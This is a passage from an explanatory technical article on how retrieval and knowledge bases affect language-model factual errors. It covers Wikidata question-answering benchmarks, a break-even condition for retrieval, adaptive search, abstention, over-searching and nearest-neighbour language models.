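Scores are high for single facts, but progress hasn't been limited to longer chains. The table compares the F1 scores of GRISP and WikiSP, a system from 2023. Walter and Bast ran both with the same language model.

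| Questions about Wikidata | WikiSP | GRISP | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQuestions (single facts) | 80.1 | 91.1 | 11.0 |
| LC-QuAD 2.0 (mostly complex questions) | 58.9 | 77.5 | 18.6 |
| SPINACH (complex questions from real users) | 26.7 | 33.9 | 7.2 |

A question's difficulty depends on more than the number of steps it takes. On Freebase, an older knowledge base, GRISP scored 79.5 on WebQuestionsSP and 79.0 on ComplexWebQuestions, whose questions take more steps, after training on similar questions for both. SPINACH has no training questions, so GRISP had to learn from a different set. GRASP with GPT-4.1, an agent that explores the graph without special training, scored 43.9 on SPINACH, 10 points more than GRISP. But it scored 5 points less than GRISP on WikiWebQuestions, a generally simpler set with its own training questions.

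Published scores for other recent systems can be misleading. Some move through the graph one relation at a time, and many of these are given the identifier of the question's subject in advance, so their scores don't measure entity linking. The scoring can also be generous. The 2026 system GraphWalker is scored by the best word overlap between any of its answers and any right answer. When Walter and Bast ran it on 200 questions, it scored 89.1 by that measure but 42.2 by theirs, compared with 79.9 for GRISP. These results all compare graph systems with one another, so they don't show whether a graph beats document search on the same questions.

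### Missing and outdated facts

A knowledge base can't return a fact that nobody has entered, even if the query is perfect. In *Detecting Knowledge Inconsistencies Across Text, Tables, and Knowledge Graphs* (Wei, Ehrhart and Troncy, 2026), three language models wrote Wikidata queries for 2,870 questions that Wikipedia's tables and text can answer. Between 71 and 90 per cent of the attempts produced a query that ran, and 50 to 64 per cent of those queries returned a value, so only 41 to 51 per cent of the questions got one. Only 32 to 39 per cent of the returned values fully matched Wikipedia, though some of the others were just more detailed.

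These rates reflect both gaps in Wikidata and badly written queries, which Wei and colleagues couldn't separate automatically. In a small manual check, missing information explained half of the empty results. In one of their examples, Wikidata had entries for the television series *Decoupled* and its director, Hardik Mehta, but no statement connecting them. In another, it had no entry for Angie Barker, a member of a college sports hall of fame. It also didn't distinguish the first 100-metre semi-final at the 2012 Olympics from the second, so the query returned Usain Bolt instead of Justin Gatlin.

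An old statement can look as exact as a current one. Disagreements caused by changes over time made up 1 to 3 per cent of the comparisons, and the knowledge base wasn't always the outdated source. For the season finale of *Designated Survivor*, Wikipedia's table gave a date in 2018, while Wikidata gave the 2019 finale of a later season. Wikidata can attach a date or other detail to a statement, but according to Shen and colleagues only 36 per cent of its statements have one. About 28 per cent have no source.

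An empty result should warn the model that it has nothing to base an answer on, but some systems treat it as a sign of a bad query and keep trying. If GRISP's query returns nothing, the system tries other candidates and outputs the first query that returns something. This helps when it has chosen the general term "pulp fiction" instead of the film. But if record 501 listed no school, the same procedure could lead it to record 502 and Northfield College. GRISP's language model can prevent this by rejecting the botanist as a candidate, so the outcome again depends on telling the two people apart.

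The model can also fill the gap from memory, much as it does when a retrieved passage lacks the answer. Wei and colleagues inspected five failed queries of one type and saw this in one of them. The answer then has all the weaknesses of parametric knowledge, but a user who knows the system consulted a database has more reason to believe it.

Knowledge bases tend to have gaps where models do. Wikidata has roughly 100 million entities with an average of about 17 statements each, but the number varies widely. *Think Before You Link* took the lowest-ranked 5 per cent of entities on each of several measures, including page views, number of Wikidata statements and number of language editions, and compared the groups. On average, any two groups shared 37 per cent of their entities, whereas they would share about 5 per cent if the measures were unrelated. An entity that few people read about is therefore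 more likely than others to have a thin record. The true overlap could be larger, because the test included only entities with an English Wikipedia article, which excludes people like Angie Barker.

But the overlap is far from complete. The Muttahida Qaumi Movement, a Pakistani political party, has a short English article but many connections in Wikidata. For subjects like this, a knowledge base can supply facts that a model had little chance to learn from English text.

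## When combining a model with retrieval reduces errors

Adding a search to a model prevents some errors and causes others. Let $e_0$ be the share of questions that a model gets wrong on its own, $e_1$ its error rate when the right evidence is in the prompt, and $e_2$ its error rate after a search that missed it. If the right evidence reaches the model with probability $h$, retrieval reduces errors when

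$$h\,e_1 + (1-h)\,e_2 < e_0$$

Abstentions don't count as errors here. The same condition applies to a knowledge base, where $h$ is the chance that the query returns the right record. Solving for $h$ gives the success rate that a search needs to break even:

$$h > \frac{e_2 - e_0}{e_2 - e_1}$$

If a failed search does no harm, so that $e_2$ is no higher than $e_0$, the right-hand side is zero or negative, and any search that sometimes succeeds will reduce errors. Retrieval can therefore increase errors only if failed searches make the model less accurate than it is alone, or if the model misreads good evidence.

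The table shows two invented cases. In both, the search succeeds 80 per cent of the time and the model misuses good evidence 3 per cent of the time.

| | Common fact | Rare fact |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate alone ($e_0$) | 5% | 60% |
| Error rate after a failed search ($e_2$) | 30% | 70% |
| Error rate with retrieval | 8.4% | 16.4% |
| The same, if abstention removes half the errors after failed searches | 5.4% | 9.4% |
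| Search success needed to break even, without abstention | 93% | 15% |

For the common fact, 20 failed searches in every hundred produce six errors, more than the model would have made with no search at all. Failed searches could do little harm for the rare fact, because the model would rarely have answered correctly without search. Abstention lowers the error rate from 16.4 to 9.4 per cent, but it leaves seven questions in a hundred unanswered and gives the user no more right answers. The calculation assumes that the model withholds only wrong answers, which is optimistic.

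A search may also succeed less often for rare facts. If it found only 40 per cent of them, the error rate would be 43 per cent, still well below 60 per cent.

### The first tests on rare facts

To test a search that never fails, Kandpal and colleagues gave GPT-Neo models the 300 words around the answer from the right Wikipedia page, which sets $h$ to 1. Accuracy rose sharply, especially for rare facts. It was now higher for rare facts than for common ones, perhaps because questions about rare facts tend to be simpler. They then used BM25, the keyword search, to fetch three paragraphs for each question. BM25 found rare facts slightly less often than common ones, but the models still did better with it than without it at every level of frequency, probably because these fairly weak models had a high $e_0$ even for common facts.

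A stronger model starts with more correct answers that retrieval can turn wrong. *When Not to Trust Language Models* compares GPT-3's answers on PopQA with and without one paragraph retrieved by Contriever, an embedding search. The paragraph turned a wrong answer into a right one for 17 per cent of the questions and did the reverse for 10 per cent. The paper also gives the share of paragraphs in each group that contained the answer, which is enough to calculate the terms of the condition.

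| Share of questions without a right answer | Paragraph had the answer (42% of questions) | Paragraph lacked it (58%) | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 alone | 49% | 78% | 66% |
| GPT-3 with the paragraph | 16% | 90% | 59% |

Here $e_1$ is 16 per cent and $e_2$ is 90 per cent, and failed searches raised GPT-3's error rate by about 12 percentage points on the questions they affected. The first row also shows that searches tended to succeed on questions GPT-3 was more likely to answer correctly without them, so some of the benefit went to questions that needed it less. These rates count any answer that isn't right as an error, and the paper doesn't report abstentions separately.

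*When Not to Trust Language Models* reduced errors by searching only for unpopular subjects. For each type of question, the researchers chose the popularity threshold that gave the highest accuracy on a separate set of questions. Below the threshold, the system searched with Contriever. Above it, GPT-3 wrote its own background paragraph before answering. This left 53.5 per cent of questions without a right answer, compared with about 59 per cent for the best method that treated every question alike. Searching selectively also cut the cost of using GPT-3 by up to half. On EntityQuestions, which has few popular subjects, the saving was 15 per cent, with no change in accuracy. Models with fewer than 10 billion weights gained much less, because their recall was so poor that the system searched for almost every question.

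A subject's popularity is a crude guide to which facts a model can recall. Maekawa, Iso and colleagues (2024) found in *Retrieval Helps or Hurts?* that models can recall common kinds of fact about uncommon subjects, so they used the frequency of both the subject and the kind of fact to decide when to retrieve. Both approaches require the system to identify the question's subject first, and entity linking can introduce errors at that step.

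### Searching when the model is unsure

A model's own uncertainty could be a better guide, since it can vary between questions about the same subject. *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?* (Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues, 2025) compared 35 ways of deciding when to search, all with Llama 3.1 8B, BM25 and Wikipedia. One of the simplest lets the model answer from memory and measures the entropy at each token, which is high when many tokens are about equally likely. If the highest entropy in the answer suggests that the model can't answer correctly from memory, the system searches and the model answers again. The table shows the share of questions the model didn't answer correctly in six sets of 500.

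| Questions | Never search | Always search | Search when unsure | Share searched when unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 36.4% | 39.0% | 35.0% | 22% |
| Natural Questions | 55.4% | 50.4% | 49.4% | 73% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 68.2% | 62.6% | 62.4% | 95% |
| HotpotQA | 71.4% | 59.0% | 58.6% | 99% |
| SQuAD | 82.4% | 68.8% | 68.8% | 100% |
| MuSiQue | 89.4% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 100% |

Always searching made results worse on TriviaQA, where the model knew the most. This is the common-fact case, in which a low $e_0$ leaves little room for improvement. But the difference is only 13 questions, so it could be chance. Searching also didn't help on MuSiQue, where $e_0$ was very high. This is probably because $h$ was low, since one keyword search rarely finds all the facts a question combines.

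Always searching takes one search and one call to the language model per question. Searching when unsure takes an extra call whenever the first answer looks doubtful. On TriviaQA, it averaged 1.2 calls per question, made about a fifth as many searches as always searching, and gave the best result of the three. On SQuAD and MuSiQue, it called the model twice for every question and did no better than always searching.

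Several searches per question worked better on questions that take several steps. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, a method called DRAGIN reduced the share of questions without a right answer to 54.4 per cent, using 5.8 model calls and 2.9 searches per question. Its uncertainty scores identified poorly what the model already knew, so the benefit probably came from a higher $h$ rather than better decisions about when to search. More model calls don't guarantee a better result. On MuSiQue, Rowen Hybrid used 80 calls per question and still failed to give a right answer to 89.8 per cent of the questions. Moskvoretskii and colleagues count only right answers, so their results don't show whether any method reduced fabrications by making the model abstain more.

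All such methods can fail when a model is confident and wrong. In the associative-memory example, the neighbour's answer had a probability of 95 per cent, so a system that searches only when unsure would skip a search it needed. Ni and colleagues found signs of this problem in real models. When ChatGPT named the wrong director or performer, it tended to be more confident if that person often appeared in Wikipedia articles with the film or song. The correlation was 0.50 for films and 0.66 for songs after accounting for the popularity of the subject and the answer, but only 0.04 for basketball players' birthplaces.

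Across six models, average confidence in wrong answers was 77 per cent. Adjusting confidence with popularity data lowered that average to 25 per cent and cut the overall calibration error from 36 to 5 points. A system that used the adjusted figures would probably search more often when the model gives a famous wrong answer, but it would need popularity data for every answer.

A model can also decide for itself when to look things up. In *Adaptive Retrieval helps Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), a model given that choice looked things up for only 92 of 1,319 maths problems, and its choice not to was a good sign that its answer was right. But maths problems depend more on reasoning than on recall, so this may not hold for questions that depend on recall, such as the title of a dissertation.

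### Checking the evidence before answering

Another option is to search first and then decide whether the results justify an answer. Joren and colleagues did this by combining the model's own estimate of whether its answer was right with a separate model's judgement of whether the retrieved text was sufficient. A simple statistical model used both to estimate the risk of fabrication, and the system abstained when the risk was above a chosen threshold.

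A lower threshold always means fewer wrong answers, because the system answers fewer questions. To separate this effect from better judgement, Joren and colleagues compared their method with one that used only the model's confidence, with both answering the same share of questions. On HotpotQA, with Gemini 1.5 Pro answering about 70 per cent of the questions, the sufficiency check raised the accuracy of those answers by more than 5 points. For every hundred questions asked, that means at least three or four more right answers and as many fewer wrong ones. Both methods leave the other 30 or so questions unanswered, so refusing probably accounts for most of the fall in errors compared with answering everything.

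For Gemma 2 27B on MuSiQue, the check added nothing. The model was right on only 18 per cent of the questions, and its own confidence already identified most of the errors that the system could predict. Measuring confidence also took more computation for open models such as Gemma, because Joren and colleagues sampled 20 answers to each question and made five further requests to judge whether an answer was right. They asked the commercial models for a probability instead.

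Some recent models abstain fairly well without a separate check. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (November 2026), Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly tested four open models on hard research questions that each had answered wrongly from memory. They gave the models passages on the topic that lacked the answer, parts of relevant documents that also lacked it, or a set that included it. In about three quarters of the trials, the conversation also contained the model's earlier wrong answer.

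| Share of responses that abstained | On-topic passages | Relevant documents without the answer | Passages with the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 58% | 43% | 1% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 42% | 28% | 1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32% | 21% | 2% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | under 1% | under 1% | 0% |

The hypothetical cases assumed that abstention removes half the errors after a failed search. That looks realistic for Gemma but far too optimistic for Nemotron. Gemma also lost almost no correct answers by abstaining, since it rarely abstained when the passages contained the answer. The three models that abstained did so less often when the passages were more relevant, which is consistent with the effect of insufficient context, though some of the extra answers they gave may have been right.

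Improving the search can therefore raise $h$ and $e_2$ together. *When Does Selection Replace Extraction?* (2026) describes tests of programs that search an AI agent's past conversations, including 209 questions about things that nobody had mentioned. With three retrieved passages, plain similarity search led to a correct abstention on 63.6 per cent of these questions. The figure dropped to 48.8 per cent when a language model reranked the passages to put the most relevant first, so the better-looking evidence did more harm. With 20 passages, similarity search dropped to 47.8 per cent, about as low as reranking with three, while reranking rose to 53.1 per cent.

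### Questions that no search can answer

Some questions have no answer to find, such as who won the 2030 World Cup. For these, $h$ is zero and only $e_2$ matters. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 1,188 questions. Half were unanswerable because they concerned unknown facts, contained a false premise or left out essential information.

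With search, the models answered 69 per cent of the answerable questions correctly, up from 56 per cent, but abstained on only 48 per cent of the unanswerable ones, down from about 54. The average makes this harm look much more widespread than it was, because much of the drop came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which fell from 61 to 28 per cent. The other eight fell by only 2.5 points on average, and one of them, Kimi-K2, abstained slightly more often with search.

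Search also doubled the number of tokens used per correct response, from 382 to 765. In this measure, Xie and colleagues count all the tokens a model writes, a quarter of the tokens it reads and 500 tokens for each search. When they let OpenAI's o4-mini search up to 19 times, accuracy rose sharply with the first search and peaked at about seven searches, while correct abstentions kept falling and tokens per correct response kept rising.

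Models trained to use search may overuse it. Xie and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning often rewards only the final answer, so models aren't rewarded for stopping early or abstaining. Among three related OpenAI models, o4-mini-deep-research, which was built for long research tasks, had the highest accuracy on answerable questions but abstained least. It used 38,900 tokens per correct response, 221 times as many as GPT-4o-mini without search. The models differ in more than their search training, so the comparison can't show how much that training contributed to these results.

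Instructions helped more than changes to the document collection. The table gives averages for six models with search.

| Remedy | Right on answerable questions | Abstained on unanswerable questions | Tokens per correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 50.2% | 733 |
| Telling the model that it may abstain | 69.9% | 60.2% | 555 |
| Showing examples of abstention | 69.6% | 63.4% | 584 |
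| Asking first whether the question has an answer | 69.9% | 61.5% | 664 |
| Adding documents that say the answer is unknown | 70.9% | 53.8% | 736 |

Showing examples raised correct abstentions by 13 percentage points and lowered right answers by about 2. If both count equally as correct responses, showing examples increases the total when more than about 12 per cent of questions are unanswerable. The threshold is lower for someone who minds a fabrication more than a missing answer.

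Adding documents had little effect, although models usually abstained when everything they retrieved indicated that a question had no answer. GPT-4o-mini abstained 91 per cent of the time in that case, compared with 18 per cent when every retrieved document seemed to support some answer. But few documents state that something is unknown, and the added ones may have ranked too low to reach the model.

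### Evidence that arrives and goes unused

A search engine can list the right page without the model reading it. Pagadala and colleagues had Qwen3.5 and Nemotron run their own searches, with a wrong answer already in the conversation. Showing 20 results per search instead of 5 raised the share of relevant documents found by 8.6 points, but raised accuracy by only about 0.5 points. Even when the researchers put the right page at the top of the list, the models often didn't open it.

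The condition implies that a small increase in $h$ should reduce errors by roughly that increase times $e_2 - e_1$. When the researchers put a decisive passage directly into the prompt instead of an irrelevant one, accuracy rose by 51 points for Qwen3.5 and 22 for Nemotron. The average gain is 37 points, so 8.6 points of additional recall should raise accuracy by about 3 points, if the models read the passages they retrieve. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the measured change is −5 to 6 points, which is consistent with both a 3-point gain and no effect.

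Nemotron gained less because it often failed to finish. In 19 of 51 attempts, it had the decisive passage but kept searching until it reached its limit, then gave no answer. Missing answers lower accuracy without adding fabrications.

A wrong answer earlier in the conversation raises $e_1$. With the right passages in the prompt and no search tools, a confident wrong answer of this kind lowered Nemotron's accuracy by 16 points. When the user insisted on the wrong answer, accuracy fell by 33 points for Nemotron and 13 for gpt-oss. When gpt-oss lost a right answer this way, it abstained more often than it repeated the error. A system that answers from memory first and searches only when unsure should therefore delete its first answer before it tries again.

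### Mixing stored examples into the prediction

All these systems put the evidence in the prompt. A nearest-neighbour language model, or kNN-LM, instead changes the probability of each word directly. To build one, Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, ran a trained model over a large text and stored an entry for every token. Each entry contains the internal vector $k_i$ for the preceding text and the token $v_i$ that came next. When the model writes, a program finds the stored vectors nearest to the current one, $f(x)$, and gives their tokens more weight the closer they are:

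$$p_{\text{kNN}}(y) \propto \sum_{i:\,v_i = y} e^{-d(k_i,\, f(x))}$$

where $d$ is the squared distance between two vectors. It then mixes the result with the model's own prediction:

$$p(y) = \lambda\, p_{\text{kNN}}(y) + (1-\lambda)\, p_{\text{LM}}(y)$$

As in the associative memory, every nearby example adds to the score of its own answer. But here the examples stay separate, so anyone can look up which ones influenced a word.

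On Wikipedia text, with $\lambda$ at 0.25 and 1,024 neighbours per token, combining the model with retrieval reduced perplexity from 18.65 to 16.12. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the average penalty $-\log p$, so at a value of 16 the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 16 equally likely words. The collection had 103 million entries and took about two hours to index on one processor. Khandelwal and colleagues found that retrieval helped most with rare patterns such as names and facts. They also trained a model on 100 million tokens and had it retrieve from 3 billion. Its perplexity was 13.73, compared with 15.17 for a model trained on all 3 billion. According to *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023), the gain goes beyond the usual benefit of averaging two models.

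Better word prediction didn't lead to better answers. In *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024) gave three models with 7 or 8 billion weights a 44-gigabyte collection of general text, including Wikipedia, to retrieve from. Retrieval lowered Llama 3's perplexity from 9.70 to 9.32, while the model's score went from 23.6 to 24.0 on Natural Questions and from 25.1 to 24.5 on HotpotQA. The paper's text mentions a 3-point drop on these questions, but its figures show changes of less than 1 point for all three models. *KNN-LM Does Not Improve Open-ended Text Generation* (2023) reports that the method can make longer texts worse.

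Some of the errors are simple substitutions. Asked for the largest supermarket chain in the UK, a model alone correctly answered Tesco, but with the stored examples it answered Asda, because one stored passage had "Asda" after the words "Supermarket giant". A calculation with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the model gives Tesco 45 per cent, Asda 35 and Morrisons 20, and the three nearest stored examples are for Asda at distance 1, Tesco at 2 and Morrisons at 3. The neighbours then give Asda 67 per cent and Tesco 24. With $\lambda$ at 0.25, the mixture ranks Asda first, with 43 per cent to Tesco's 40.

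In another case, the model alone correctly answered a question about a heavy bomber with the B-17 Flying Fortress, but with the stored examples it answered "The B-25 Mitchell". Among the retrieved passages ending in "B-", one was followed by "17" and two by "25". The program searches for neighbours again at every token, so an answer can begin correctly and then switch to another aircraft.

Geng and colleagues also tested the method with the right answer always among the neighbours. Llama 3's score rose to 46 on Natural Questions and 50 on HotpotQA. Ordinary retrieval was therefore missing useful examples (low $h$), but even with perfect retrieval the model reached only about half the maximum score, so $e_1$ was high as well. The value of $\lambda$ that made the right answers to some HotpotQA questions most probable was close to zero. A fixed $\lambda$ applies the neighbours to every word,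 including those the model already knows, so it has the same disadvantage as searching for every common fact.

### Looking facts up only during training

Developers can also use a document collection to lower $e_0$, so that the model needs fewer searches. *Beyond Math and Code* (Fan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) trains models with CorVer, a method that rewards sentences whose subject and object often appear close together in Wikipedia. The researchers checked 700 sentences by hand and found that 24 per cent were correct among those whose pair never appeared together, compared with 81 per cent among those whose pair did so at least 20 times. CorVer therefore subtracts 0.2 from a sentence's reward in the first case and adds 0.1 in the second. It also rewards a correct final answer.

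The share of questions that Qwen3-8B failed to answer correctly fell from 78.5 to 72.4 per cent on PopQA and from 97.0 to 95.1 per cent on SimpleQA. Training the 4- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models took under two hours on average on one high-end chip, and the trained models answer without looking anything up. Even after the improvement on PopQA, $e_0$ is so high that a search would still help with most rare facts.

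These figures don't show whether the model fabricates less. Training penalizes a refusal as much as a wrong answer, which favors guessing, so some of the additional right answers may have come with additional wrong ones. The results for KnowRL, a rival method that encourages abstention, could instead hide a drop in fabrication. Longer training made Qwen3-4B refuse more questions without getting more right, and the accuracy measure gives no credit for those refusals, even if they replaced fabrications.
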